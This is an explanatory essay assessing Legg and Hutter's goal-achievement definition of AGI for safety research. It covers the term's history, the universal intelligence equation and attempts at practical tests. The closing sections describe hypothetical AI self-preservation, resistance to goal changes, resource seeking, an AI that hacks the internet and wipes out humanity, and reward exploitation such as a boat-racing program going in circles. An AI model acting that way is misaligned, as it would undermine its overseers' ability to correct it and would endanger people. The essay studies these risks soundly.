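# Is "achieving goals across many environments" a good working definition of AGI for safety research?

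## What a working definition of AGI is for

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that can do most of the intellectual work people do, rather than a single task such as playing chess. More precise definitions differ. Some are based on a comparison with a skilled adult or on how much paid work the system could take over, while others don't refer to people at all. In September 2026, OpenAI said that AGI might have arrived with its model Astra. Musser pointed out in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that AGI had arrived several years earlier by some older definitions, but that AI systems still lack essential faculties by others.

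AI safety researchers have often used a broad one-sentence definition, which describes intelligence as an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed it in *Universal Intelligence* (2007) as an "informal working definition" and then turned it into an equation. Whether it is a good working definition for safety research depends on what researchers need a definition for.

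### Where the term came from

The earliest known use of "artificial general intelligence" is in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a paper Mark Gubrud of the University of Maryland wrote for a 1997 conference on molecular nanotechnology. He feared an arms race between states whose factories and armies no longer depended on people. By "advanced artificial general intelligence" he meant systems that at least equal the human brain in complexity and speed, can reason with general knowledge, and can take a person's place almost anywhere in industry or the military. They did not have to work like a brain or be conscious.

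Computer scientists arrived at the term separately. Around 2002, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel was editing a book with Cassio Pennachin on approaches to broadly capable AI. As Goertzel recalls in *Who coined the term "AGI"?*, their provisional title, "Real AI", was too controversial, so he emailed friends for alternatives, and Legg suggested "artificial general intelligence". Goertzel heard about Gubrud's paper only some years later. *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) dates the term's first use among computer scientists to 2001. Legg, who also helped write the broad definition, co-wrote that paper, which proposes one of the definition's main rivals.

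"Strong AI" was the obvious alternative, but the philosopher John Searle had already used it for the thesis that a computer with the right program really has a mind. Its opposite, "weak AI", also seemed an unkind name for a program like Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov.

Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, was part of the reason for wanting a new term. In Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell describes the term as an attempt to return to AI's original goal of broadly capable machines, when much of the field was training computers for single tasks. But Joanna Bryson, who worked in AI at the time, remembers it as "a pejorative" that dismissed everyone else's research as frivolous.

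Ben Goertzel used the term "AGI" to build a research community, as he describes in *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field* (2013), an interview by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety nonprofit. The first workshop took place in Bethesda in 2006, and annual conferences followed from 2008. He found that many researchers had been hiding their interest in general intelligence because they feared for their reputations. He kept the meetings open to every approach, and they drew logicians, cognitive modellers and prediction theorists. A term used to bring researchers together can stay vague, and nobody at these meetings needed a threshold for deciding whether a system counted as AGI.

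### Agents, environments and abilities

In the broad definition, an agent is anything that receives observations and chooses actions, and its environment is whatever it interacts with. When Deep Blue plays chess, the program is the agent, and the board and the opponent are its environment. The definition does not restrict how the agent works inside, and Legg and Hutter allow it to be a person pressing buttons on a keyboard.

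A goal is whatever counts as success. Legg and Hutter include one because intelligence that never pursued anything would be unobservable and have no practical effect. They could not assume that every machine understands instructions, so they have the environment send the agent a reward, a number that measures how well it is doing, much as a trainer gives an animal treats. An environment therefore includes the goal, and it can be a puzzle, a game or a job as well as a physical place.

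Capability is how well a system can perform, or how hard a task it can do. Generality is how evenly that capability extends across different kinds of task. Musser contrasts pocket calculators, which are superhuman but narrow, with the first large language models, which were barely articulate yet general. Generality takes more than a long list of skills. MIRI's *What is AGI?* (2013) describes a hypothetical "Kludge AI", a bundle of the best narrow programs of the day, which would be terrible at most tasks, mediocre at some and superhuman at a few. The essay notes that individual people have a rather similar profile, but the bundle would still lack general intelligence because it could not necessarily cope with unfamiliar problems or apply what it learned in one field to another.

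Autonomy is how far a system acts without human direction. A language model has more autonomy when it works alone on a day-long project than when it answers one question at a time, though its underlying abilities may be identical in both cases. The broad definition does not mention autonomy, but OpenAI's charter requires it, defining AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work".

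### Definition, test and threshold

People often confuse a definition of intelligence, a test for it, and the threshold for calling a system AGI. Medicine distinguishes the equivalents for fever. The definition corresponds to an account of what temperature is, the test to a thermometer, and the threshold to the 38 degrees at which a doctor says the patient has a fever.

Legg and Hutter use randomness to argue that a definition should be kept separate from its tests. An infinite sequence of digits is random, roughly, if it has no regularity that anyone could use to compress it. Nobody can check a sequence for every possible regularity, so in practice people run a set of statistical tests. But if randomness were defined as passing those tests, someone could construct a sequence with a regular pattern that passed them, and it would count as random. They argue that it is better to define a concept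 cleanly and keep improving the tests for it.

The history of AI supports them. In 1958 Allen Newell and his colleagues thought a successful chess machine would reach the core of human intellectual endeavour, and in 1976 the statistician I. J. Good still expected a program of grandmaster strength to bring machine "ultra-intelligence" very close. Programs went on to master chess through fast search, without gaining general intelligence. MIRI draws the same lesson from Google's early driverless car, which coped with the open road partly because engineers had mapped almost every street in advance. Any test chosen before the machine exists may have a similar shortcut that nobody has foreseen. Proposed tests include making coffee in a stranger's kitchen, earning a university degree and, from the AI pioneer Nils Nilsson, doing the jobs people are paid for.

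The broad definition treats intelligence as a matter of degree, so it defines AGI only once somebody chooses a threshold. The scale that Legg and Hutter built runs from an agent that acts at random, through simple learning programs, up to AIXI, an ideal agent that no computer could run. No point on it is marked as AGI. They were not sure where a human would fall on the scale, and wondered whether people would score much higher than some learning algorithms.

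MIRI took these two steps in the summer of 2013. Its *What is Intelligence?* (2013) adopted the broad definition, with a correction for the resources an agent uses. Two months later, MIRI turned to AGI and leaned towards Nilsson's employment test. This second step brought humans back into the definition, although the broad version had been attractive because it didn't refer to them.

It also brings in choices that are easy to overlook. In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) asks which humans, which tasks, and what conditions of access and effort are meant by "better than the average human at cognitive tasks". Morris and colleagues answer some of these questions explicitly. Their "Competent AGI" performs at least as well as the median skilled adult on most non-physical tasks. They count only adults who have the relevant skill, so a machine's English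 prose is compared with that of fluent writers. They don't specify which tasks to include.

### What safety researchers use a definition for

Pei Wang's *On Defining Artificial Intelligence* distinguishes a dictionary definition, which reports how people use a word, from a working definition, which states how a researcher proposes to use it. Critics can refute a working definition by showing that it serves its purpose badly, but not by objecting that most people mean something else by "intelligence". Safety researchers have at least four purposes for a definition of AGI, and these favor different definitions.

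The plainest use of a working definition is to pick out the systems that deserve concern. A research group has to decide what it is studying, and a regulator has to decide whom a rule covers. Mitchell and Wang both told Scientific American that whom a rule covers could depend on the definition of AGI a government adopts. A definition may miss a dangerous system or include a great many harmless ones.

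A definition may also serve as a premise in an argument about risk, and Gubrud's paper is an early example. He argued that if machines could replace human brains throughout military production, that production could expand without waiting for people and go into action without their resistance, so rival states would feel pressure to start building first. This argument depends only on the machines' ability to stand in for people at work, not on whether they feel anything. The conclusion would not have followed if he had defined AGI as a machine that converses like a person. For this use, a definition has to include the property that makes the systems dangerous, and preferably little else.

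Forecasts of AGI depend heavily on how it is defined. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median forecast was 2047 for machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and 2116 for the full automation of labour, which also requires that somebody deploy the machines. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in the RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, cite this 69-year gap as a sign of how much the choice of target changes the forecast. They add that different framings of the same target shift estimates by ten to fifteen years. However, people who share a definition and look at the same data still reach very different conclusions about timing and risk.

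The last purpose, triggering precautions, is the most demanding. Sarma and colleagues want planners to decide in advance what would make them revise their assumptions. Their two examples are AI systems that complete software projects of several weeks on their own and AI systems that automate more than half of AI research, and neither example mentions AGI. When a trigger does use the term, the parties have a stake in how it is interpreted. According to leaked documents, OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft tied AGI to $100 billion in profits. Fletcher and Khan (2026), in *Pathways to AGI*, warn that such a clause may reward delay and vagueness about what a system can do.

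Much safety work doesn't need a definition of AGI. Aguilera Briones thinks that disputes over the arrival of AGI cannot be settled without one, but grants that research on how systems behave and what risks they pose can proceed without the label. MIRI made a similar point about "self-driving car", a phrase that engineers had used loosely since the 1930s with no obvious harm to their progress. These points support using an imprecise definition in an argument or a research programme, but they give little support for using one in a treaty.

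### Standards for judging one

Wang takes his standards from the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, who proposed in 1950 that a good replacement for a vague everyday concept should be similar to the old concept, exact, fruitful and simple. Chen (2026) judges six definitions of intelligence by the same four standards. The standards suit science in general, but how they apply in safety research depends on its purposes.

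Carnap's requirement of simplicity applies unchanged to safety research, because every extra clause in a definition is one more thing to establish before arguing about risk. But Carnap ranked simplicity last. In the passage that Wang reproduces in *Working Definition*, he says a concept should be only as simple as the other requirements permit.

A working definition of AGI needs to be exact enough to apply to real systems. Anyone who uses it to classify systems, forecast their arrival or set a trigger for action must be able to judge, at least roughly, how close a real system comes to meeting it. That requires some obtainable evidence, though not a finished test, which Legg and Hutter were right not to demand of a definition.

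For safety researchers, a definition of AGI is fruitful if knowing that a system meets it helps them understand what harm the system could do. A single label can fail to provide this information even when it is accurate. Morris and colleagues observe that the order in which a system gains its skills may matter for safety, and that it could be bad for a system to become strong at chemical engineering before it is strong at ethical reasoning.

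A working definition should also be independent of human peculiarities. Wang argues that people talk sensibly about animal and machine intelligence, and that a definition based on human biology or history would rule out both by fiat. For safety, a more pressing reason is that a machine can be dangerous without resembling a person. Gubrud expected AI systems to be only roughly humanlike and to become more capable without passing through human equivalence. Wang also warns against a definition so broad that it counts a list-sorting program as intelligent.

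Similarity to ordinary usage matters less, and Carnap allowed "considerable differences" from it. It still matters somewhat, because officials and the public will understand "AGI" in its ordinary sense however researchers define it.

These standards conflict, and Wang thinks each researcher ends up weighting them subjectively. Knowing what the definition is for can settle some of the weighting. Someone constructing an argument can give up applicability for simplicity, while someone writing a trigger would prefer a list of observable signs, even if it is less elegant than a single sentence. A definition that suits one of them may be nearly useless to the other.

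Researchers have proposed several alternatives to the broad definition. Morris and colleagues compare machines with skilled human adults over a wide range of tasks. François Chollet, an AI researcher, holds that intelligence is how efficiently a system acquires new skills, regardless of how many it already has. Others accept the broad definition as an account of ability but want to leave goals and autonomy out of it. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) urges researchers to give up AGI as a target. Others would replace it in safety work with AI's effects on the world or with specific dangerous capabilities.

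## Intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in many environments

Legg and Hutter started with psychologists' definitions of human intelligence, collecting ten that seemed to them to share an outlook. Alfred Binet, who developed the first modern intelligence test in 1905, stressed judgement and "the faculty of adapting oneself to circumstances". W. V. Bingham described intelligence as the ability to solve new problems. Robert Sternberg described it as skill in achieving whatever you want in life, whether good grades or a career in basketball. Dean Simonton's definition was the closest to Legg and Hutter's eventual wording. He described a cluster of abilities that lead to "successful adaptation to a wide range of environments".

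All ten definitions involve a person dealing with a situation outside themselves. Words like "success" and "profit" imply a goal, though the psychologists don't specify which one. They also emphasize learning and adapting, which implies that the person doesn't fully know the situation in advance and must be ready for a range of situations. Legg and Hutter combined these features into the broad definition.

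The broad definition leaves out reasoning, planning and learning, which many people would mention first. Legg and Hutter discuss a statement, signed by 52 experts, that includes all three. They don't dispute that these capacities matter, but they treat intelligence as the effect of having them. An agent that couldn't plan would fail in many environments, so a definition based on success already takes planning into account. Legg and Hutter therefore don't have to list the necessary capacities, and their definition allows for machines that succeed by means humans don't have.

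Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, objects that successful adaptation results from intelligence and shouldn't define it. Birds migrate partly by instinct, and tardigrades survive freezing and high pressure, yet few people would call a tardigrade intelligent. Legg and Hutter could answer that toughness helps in only a few of the environments their definition covers. But Chen is right that their definition doesn't explain why an agent succeeds.

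They also left out the resources an agent uses, which MIRI later included. They argue that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, nobody would think the rat more intelligent for having a smaller brain. Learning efficiently from experience does raise an agent's score on their measure, because it leaves the agent more time to benefit from what it has learned.

### The cycle of action and reward

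Legg and Hutter turned the sentence into an equation using a framework from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn from rewards. The environment sends the agent an observation and a reward, the agent responds with an action, and the cycle repeats.

Their example is the Two Coins Game. In each round someone tosses two 50-cent coins, and before they settle the player guesses how many will land heads. A correct guess wins both coins. The player is the agent, the guess is its action, how the coins land is its observation, and the reward is a dollar or nothing. With fair coins the best policy is always to guess one head, which is right half the time. If each coin instead lands heads 80% of the time, two heads come up in 64% of rounds, and an agent that keeps count will eventually switch to guessing two.

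In the formal version, the agent π is a rule that gives the probability of each possible next action, given everything that has happened so far. The environment μ is a similar rule for the next observation and reward. In the Two Coins Game, μ includes both the odds of the coins and the rules for rewarding guesses, so a game that used the same coins but rewarded wrong guesses would be a different environment. Legg and Hutter concede that it would be more accurate to put the goal in a separate system outside both agent and environment, but they kept it in the environment for simplicity.

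The next problem is how to add up rewards over time. Suppose one agent immediately finds a way to earn 0.9 in every cycle. Another explores for 80 cycles, earning 0.2 on average, and then earns 1 in every cycle. After 100 cycles the first agent leads by 90 to 36, but after 1,000 the second leads by 936 to 900. Which agent is better depends on how much weight we give to later rewards.

Researchers usually handle this by discounting, so that each reward counts for slightly less than the one before. But with a discount factor of 0.95 per cycle, an agent has no reason to plan more than about 20 cycles ahead, and for any such horizon, some task requires a longer one. Looking five moves ahead is enough for tic-tac-toe but not for chess. Legg and Hutter wanted a single definition with no adjustable setting, so they restricted the environments instead, admitting only those whose total reward can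 never exceed 1. An agent's score in one environment, V(π, μ), is its expected total reward there, a number between 0 and 1.

The Two Coins Game breaks this rule because it can pay a dollar a round forever. It would qualify if the prize were half a dollar in the first round, a quarter in the second, and so on. With fair coins, an agent that always guessed one head would then have a V of 1/2, and one that guessed at random would have a V of 1/3. In *Measuring universal intelligence*, Hernández-Orallo and Dowe (2010) object that when rewards shrink like this, most of the total depends on the first few actions. After ten rounds of the modified game, less than a thousandth of the prize money is left, so an agent that took ten rounds to discover that the coins were biased would gain almost nothing from knowing it.

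### Weighting the environments

Legg and Hutter interpreted "wide range of environments" as the widest range they thought reasonable, which was every computable environment within the limit on reward. An environment is computable if a program could calculate the probabilities of what it will do next. It can still involve chance, as the coins do. They left out incomputable environments because nobody could run a test in one, and because most would have little structure for an agent to learn. They saw little disadvantage in this, since no known law of physics is incomputable in their sense.

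That still leaves infinitely many environments, and a fixed total weight can't be spread equally over them, so some have to count for more than others. Legg and Hutter based the weights on Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Someone who sees the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 expects 10 next. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also produces those four numbers, but it gives 58 as the fifth. Intelligence tests count 10 as the right answer, so they reward a preference for simple explanations. An agent in an unfamiliar environment faces the same choice between hypotheses, and if simple environments carry more weight, agents that favor simple hypotheses will score higher on average.

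*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the link between intelligence and performance in a wide range of environments, but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. The broad definition does not itself favor simple environments, so someone could accept it and still reject the equation.

Legg and Hutter measured simplicity with Kolmogorov complexity, written K. The K of a string of digits is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that prints it. A string of a trillion zeros has a low K because a short loop can print it. A string recording a trillion coin flips almost certainly has an enormous K, because no program much shorter than the string itself will print it. The K of an environment is roughly the length of the shortest program that specifies its rules. That length depends on which computer runs the program, so Legg and Hutter had to fix a reference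 machine. The scores depend on that choice, as Leike and Hutter stress in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015).

A complex environment can be easy. Legg and Hutter imagine an environment with very intricate rules that pays the maximum reward whatever the agent does. Its Kolmogorov complexity is high, but an agent that does nothing will get a perfect score. They still weight environments by complexity because Occam's razor applies to explanations of how an environment works, regardless of how easy it is to earn reward there.

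The weight of an environment is 2^−K(μ), so each extra bit of complexity halves it. An environment with a complexity of 1 bit would have a weight of 1/2, and one with a complexity of 10 bits has a weight of 1/1,024. Multiplying an agent's score in each environment by the weight of that environment, and adding up the results, gives its universal intelligence, Υ (the Greek letter upsilon):

Υ(π) = Σ 2^−K(μ) × V(π, μ)

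The sum runs over all the environments μ that Legg and Hutter admit.

### A toy example

To show how the arithmetic works with invented figures, suppose there were only three environments, with complexities of 2, 4 and 10 bits. A specialist has mastered the 10-bit environment but earns no reward in the other two. A simple learner does fairly well in the 2-bit and 4-bit environments but fails in the 10-bit one.

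| Complexity K | Weight 2^−K | Specialist's V | Learner's V |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1/4 | 0 | 0.6 |
| 4 | 1/16 | 0 | 0.4 |
| 10 | 1/1,024 | 1 | 0 |
| **Υ** | | **about 0.001** | **0.175** |

The specialist's total score is 1 × 1/1,024, or about 0.001. The learner gets 0.6 × 1/4 = 0.15 from the first environment and 0.4 × 1/16 = 0.025 from the second, for a total of 0.175. That is nearly 180 times the specialist's score, although the learner has mastered nothing. Mastering the third environment as well would raise its score only to about 0.176. The full measure is similarly lopsided. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) points out that environments with a complexity of 100 bits or less determine almost the whole score.

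### From random behavior to AIXI

Legg and Hutter rank several agents in the same way. An agent that acts at random scores very low, but above zero, because some environments give some reward whatever the agent does. Deep Blue, a specialist, has a very high V for chess, but chess has a small weight and Deep Blue can't do anything else. If the rules of chess changed, Kasparov would still be a formidable player, but Deep Blue would be useless until its engineers reworked it.

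A very basic learning program scores higher than either. It keeps a table of the observations it has received, the actions it tried and the rewards that followed. Nine times out of ten it takes the action with the best record, and otherwise it acts at random. This is enough to exploit simple regularities in many environments.

Legg and Hutter then describe environments in which this program does poorly. In one, the agent earns a reward only when its action differs from its previous one, so a program that doesn't remember its last action cannot learn to alternate. Another works like a playground slide. Resting at the bottom gives a small reward in every cycle, while climbing gives nothing at first and then a much larger reward on the way down. A program that considers only the next reward will choose to rest. Giving the program a longer memory raises its score, and so does letting it look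 two rewards ahead. The definition doesn't mention memory or planning, but agents that have them score higher. Legg and Hutter admit that it is usually hard to prove which of two more sophisticated agents has the higher Υ.

AIXI, an ideal agent that Hutter had defined several years earlier, is at the top of the scale. It initially treats every computable environment as a possible description of its situation, with simpler ones more probable. As it receives observations and rewards, it shifts probability towards the environments that predicted them best. Before each action, it evaluates every possible future under every remaining hypothesis and chooses the action with the highest expected reward. No computer could run AIXI, because K is not computable. Even if K were computable, working through all the possible futures would be infeasible.

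AIXI has the maximum score on Υ by construction, because Legg and Hutter derived the measure from a ranking of agents that Hutter had built around AIXI. Its top score is therefore not independent evidence that the measure is right. Hutter's proof that AIXI's performance becomes optimal in the long run, in any environment where a general agent can achieve this at all, is better evidence. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) still uses the scale, treating it as a continuum with AIXI at its end, and argues that AGI and superintelligence therefore don't need precisely defined thresholds.

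Legg and Hutter were unsure where humans would fall on their intelligence scale because much of the brain is specialized for handling information from human senses. People should do well in extremely simple environments, but it is hard to know how they would do in complex and abstract ones. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) describes an experiment by Insa-Cabrera and colleagues in which people did no better than Q-learning, a simple table-based learning algorithm. The environments had at most nine states, linked at random, and rewards and punishments followed a fixed random path through them. Legg and Veness suspect that such patterns suit algorithms better than people. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about where humans would fall on the scale, though it shows that Legg and Hutter's doubt was reasonable.

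### Lookup tables and incomputability

The philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that holds conversations by looking up each reply in a gigantic table. It could pass the Turing test, in which judges try to tell a computer from a human by exchanging written messages, yet it seems to have no intelligence. A big enough table could also get a high Υ. Legg and Hutter accept this, saying they "simply do not care" whether a machine that succeeds in a huge range of environments does so by a clever algorithm or an absurdly large table. They answer Searle in the same way, arguing that Υ already measures any understanding that affects performance, and that understanding with no effect on performance has no practical importance.

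This is a sensible position for safety research, because a machine that broke into a power station's network using a lookup table would do the same damage as one that did so by reasoning. But Block's objection is harder to dismiss when applied to a test, because Υ covers every computable environment, whereas any test covers a limited number, and a machine might do well on those without being able to do much else. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe cite work in which fairly simple, specialized programs got reasonable scores on some ordinary IQ tests.

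The other objection is that nobody can calculate Υ, because no program can compute K for every environment. *Measuring Intelligence through Games* (2011) traces this limitation to the halting problem, which is that no general method can tell whether a program will ever stop. Legg and Hutter reply with their comparison to randomness, which no finite set of tests captures either.

The comparison also holds for what researchers can prove. Finding a short program for an environment shows that the environment is at least that simple, but researchers usually can't prove that no shorter program exists. Similarly, finding a pattern in a sequence can show that it isn't random, but failing to find one doesn't prove that it is. However, people often need only a pass or a fail from a test of randomness, whereas they need numbers to say which of two machines is more intelligent and by how much.

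*Watts-Per-Intelligence* (2025), a study of energy use, starts from Legg and Hutter's formula but calls it "practically uncomputable" and replaces its infinite sum with a finite list of weighted tasks. The system gets a score between 0 and 1 on each task. This version can be calculated, but somebody has to choose the tasks and the weights. Legg and Hutter had wanted to base those choices on the theory of computation, so that they wouldn't depend on one culture or species.

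### Attempts at a practical test

The first usable test of this kind, the C-Test, predates the formula. Hernández-Orallo and Neus Minaya-Collado published it in 1998, using some of the same mathematics. It consists of letter sequences like those in IQ tests, except that their difficulty is calculated. The calculation uses Kt because, unlike K, it is computable. Kt adds the logarithm of a program's running time to its length. The sequence a, d, g, j has a complexity of 9, and its next letter is m. The sequence a, a, z, c, y, e, x has a complexity of 12. It interleaves a, z, y, x with a, c, e, so its next letter is g.

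Each sequence must also have only one reasonable continuation. For example, the sequence a, b, b, c, c would not qualify. The next letter is c if the nth letter appears n times, but d if every letter after the first appears twice, and neither rule is much simpler than the other. This requirement makes the test less sensitive to the choice of reference machine.

People's results on the C-Test correlated strongly with their scores on a conventional IQ test. Legg and Hutter knew of no other formal definition of intelligence that had produced a usable test. They mainly criticized it for only asking people to predict sequences, so that they never have to explore an environment or deal with the consequences of an action. Building the test also took a lot of computation. According to Legg and Veness, finding the complexity of a single 15-symbol program required running more than two trillion programs.

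Hernández-Orallo and Dowe set out to design an interactive test for any agent, whether human, animal or machine, that an examiner could stop at any moment. They argued that sampling environments according to Legg and Hutter's weights would not be enough, because many of the environments, such as those that always give the same reward, would not help tell agents apart. They therefore required that, at every point in the test, the agent still be able to affect its rewards. They also dropped the limit on total reward. In their test, rewards run from −1 to 1, and an agent that acts at random must average zero.

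Hernández-Orallo and Dowe's test begins with an environment of the lowest complexity and a time limit of one microsecond. After each environment, the time limit grows by half. Complexity rises if the agent has earned positive rewards and falls if it has earned negative ones, and no environment appears twice. A human would have no time to act at first, but after about 35 environments the limit would pass one second, and the score could start to climb. An agent can't cheat by failing on purpose to get easier environments, because the negative rewards count against it. The final score is the average reward over all the environments. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe give only illustrative results and leave open how long the test would need to assess a human or an ape well.

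Legg and Veness stayed closer to the original formula. They wrote environments in BF, a programming language with eight symbols, in which almost any string of symbols is a working program. They generated programs at random, let an agent interact with each one, and averaged the rewards. They didn't need to calculate weights because random generation already favors short programs, with each additional bit halving a program's chance of being produced. They discarded programs that ran for too long. They ran each program twice, once with its rewards reversed, so that an agent acting at random would score zero.

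They tested six kinds of agent, most of them on 10,000 samples. When the agents had 100,000 cycles in each environment, their scores came out in the expected order. The random agent scored lowest, followed by a program that only tracked the average reward for each action, and then by three increasingly refined versions of Q-learning. MC-AIXI, a program that approximates AIXI, scored highest, but it learned slowly and lost its lead when the agents had fewer cycles.

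This shows that an approximation of Υ can rank simple learning programs sensibly. It is modest evidence for the measure itself, because all the agents were reinforcement learners whose ranking the researchers could predict. Legg and Veness claim no more than this, and note that an experiment can show that the theory behaves as expected but can't confirm that a test of intelligence is correct. They had also tried only one reference machine and minor variations on it.

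Hernández-Orallo (2026), in *Artificiality's First Exam*, revises the C-Test by replacing its tiny computer with a language model. The program behind a sequence is now a description in English. For example, the sequence H, H, L, B, B, C consists of the first letters of the symbols for the chemical elements, in order. The difficulty of a question depends on the lowest-scoring hint that leads a small reference model to the right continuation. A hint's score is its length in bits plus the logarithm of the number of tokens (pieces of text) that the model processes. The less probable the hint's wording is under the model, given the sequence, the more bits it takes. Using a language model largely removes the arbitrariness of a made-up computer, but it brings human language and culture back into the measure. Hernández-Orallo accepts that as a limitation, since the questions are in English and lean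 towards Western culture.

With the open model Qwen3-14B as the reference machine, 51 of the 151 candidate questions passed every check. Hernández-Orallo gave them to twelve language models. Across all twelve, success fell as calculated difficulty rose (correlation −0.79). His estimates of the models' abilities also agreed fairly well with an existing index of AI capabilities (correlation 0.76 for the ten models on both lists). The hardest question was rated at 380 bits. The strongest model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had an expected success rate below one third from about 190 bits upwards, so a small model can help to set questions that much stronger models usually fail. The test still consists only of sequences, so Legg and Hutter's criticism of the original C-Test still applies. As a next step, Hernández-Orallo suggests small games, in which a system would have to act.

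## Why safety researchers adopted the broad definition

Safety researchers have made little use of universal intelligence as a score. The broad definition attracted them because it describes intelligence by its effects, and they worry about the effects of AGI. MIRI gave this reason in 2013, saying that people mostly want to know whether an AI performs well enough to replace human workers or to improve itself without help, and that neither depends on whether it is conscious. MIRI thought machine consciousness might matter a great deal morally, but saw no need to include it in "intelligence" when it already had its own name.

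### The power to steer outcomes

MIRI took its version of the definition from its co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) that he usually thinks of intelligence as "efficient cross-domain optimization". Optimization means steering the future towards outcomes that rank high in some order of preference, as the chess computer Deep Blue steers a game towards a win. "Cross-domain" distinguishes people from Deep Blue, bees and beavers. Bees build hives and beavers build dams, but a human engineer can look at both and design a dam with a honeycomb structure. "Efficient" distinguishes the engineer from natural selection, which also produces good designs in many domains but needs far more time.

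Yudkowsky's earlier essay *Optimization* (2008) proposes measuring a system's steering by the fraction of possible outcomes that are at least as good, under the system's own preferences, as the one it achieved. If only one in a million is that good, the system has exerted about 20 bits of optimization power, because 2²⁰ is about a million.

A commenter on Yudkowsky's *Economic Definition of Intelligence* (2008) pointed out that only two strings of ten million bits alternate perfectly between 0 and 1, so producing one of them takes 9,999,999 bits of optimization. Far more strings would play as a pleasant song, so composing a song takes fewer bits, although it is obviously harder. Yudkowsky replied that the alternating string looks easy only because people immediately see a short program that prints it. Someone guessing at random would find a song sooner. That is a fair defense of the measure,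 but it means a large number of bits is poor evidence of intelligence.

Yudkowsky argues that a powerful optimization process is the necessary and sufficient concept for discussing AI that could affect the whole world, and his argument doesn't require a numerical measure. He imagines an AI that hacks into the internet, builds molecular machinery and wipes out humanity. The outcome would be the same even if someone insisted that the AI was mechanical and "not really intelligent". An AI with very little power to steer events could do neither much good nor much harm to humanity as a whole.

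"Necessary" is slightly too strong, since a crude program in charge of a missile-warning network could cause a catastrophe by malfunctioning. But people can deal with that program as they deal with other faulty machinery, because it won't work against them. Yudkowsky makes a similar contrast with the first nuclear reactor, which operators controlled with a neutron-absorbing rod. Unlike the reactor's uranium, an AI with a goal may look for ways around whatever stands in its way.

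Yudkowsky also wanted a definition that wasn't specific to humans. He compares using IQ tests for machines to giving the Wright brothers a "Fly-Q" test based on the abilities of the average pigeon. He wanted the definition to allow for creative shortcuts, too. A chess rating measures play within the rules, but in real life a player could snatch the opponent's queen off the board, or shoot the opponent. Safety researchers especially need to anticipate such behavior, and a test confined to legal moves would miss it.

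The economist Robin Hanson raised a harder problem in the discussion of another of Yudkowsky's essays, *Measuring Optimization Power*. He asked what distinguishes intelligence from wealth and power, which also let people achieve unlikely goals. Yudkowsky proposed dividing optimization power by the resources used, though he admitted to Hanson that this was "handwaving". If one mind achieves 40 bits of optimization with a trillion computing operations and another achieves 80 bits with two trillion, they get the same score, but the second is probably much better designed.

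For safety, it is useful to know both how much power a system has and how efficiently it uses its resources. The harm it can do depends on all its resources, including money and computers. Its efficiency matters more for forecasting, because a system that uses a few computers well may become far more powerful with more of them.

Everitt, Lea and Hutter make the most direct case for the broad definition in *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018), saying that the definition "measures what matters for control". If two agents of very different intelligence have conflicting goals in a shared environment, the more intelligent one will typically succeed. So if AI systems become much more intelligent than people and have goals that conflict with ours, people will typically fail to achieve theirs.

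The informal definition supports this inference better than the equation does. A system could have a high Υ from simple, abstract environments and lose a struggle with the people who control its electricity. MIRI suggested giving more weight to the environments and goals that people care about, so that doing science would count for more than painting abstract art, and success in our solar system would count for more than success inside a black hole. This would make the measure more relevant to safety but bring back the human judgment that Legg and Hutter had tried to keep out.

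### Any goal, and the means to most goals

The broad definition doesn't specify a system's goals, which lets researchers ask what a capable system would do with a bad goal. If intelligence included wisdom or kindness by definition, a brilliant but ruthless machine would not count as intelligent. Anyone could then prove that intelligent machines are safe without making any machine safer.

In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends. His orthogonality thesis states that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal, meaning a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake. Yudkowsky supports the thesis by describing a machine that can answer the purely factual question of which actions would lead to the most paperclips. If its answers were connected to motors,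 the result would be an agent that pursues paperclips, and better answers would make it more powerful. Some people object that a truly intelligent being would see that paperclips are pointless. Bostrom answers with a character invented by the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man who cares about his future pain in the normal way unless it falls on a Tuesday. Parfit considers this attitude irrational, but the man could still be excellent at planning. Bostrom allows some exceptions, such as an intelligent mind with an urgent desire to be stupid, which might not stay intelligent for long.

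Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis states that some intermediate aims are useful for almost any final goal, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. An agent with a goal for the future has a reason to survive so that it can help achieve that goal. It also has a reason to stop anyone from changing the goal, because its future self would otherwise work for something else. But it might give up the goal if, for instance, others would then trust it to keep a bargain. Resources are also useful for many different goals. In Yudkowsky's example, building an intergalactic civilization full of happy beings requires matter and energy, and so does filling space with giant cheesecakes. The thesis relies on the idea of intelligence as success at achieving goals, since an agent that succeeds in many environments has to recognize which means are useful in most of them.

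The orthogonality thesis is a claim about what is possible, and doesn't predict which goals developers will give their systems. Yudkowsky expects trouble because human values are too complicated to reduce to an instruction such as "just make humans happy". Most known cases of AI systems exploiting a badly specified objective have been harmless, and developers could usually fix the objective. Everitt and colleagues mention a boat-racing program that went in circles and crashed into obstacles instead of winning the race. But Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) argue in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* that once capabilities are advanced enough, pursuing a fixed objective about outcomes in a complex environment tends to end in catastrophe, and they set out formal conditions for this.

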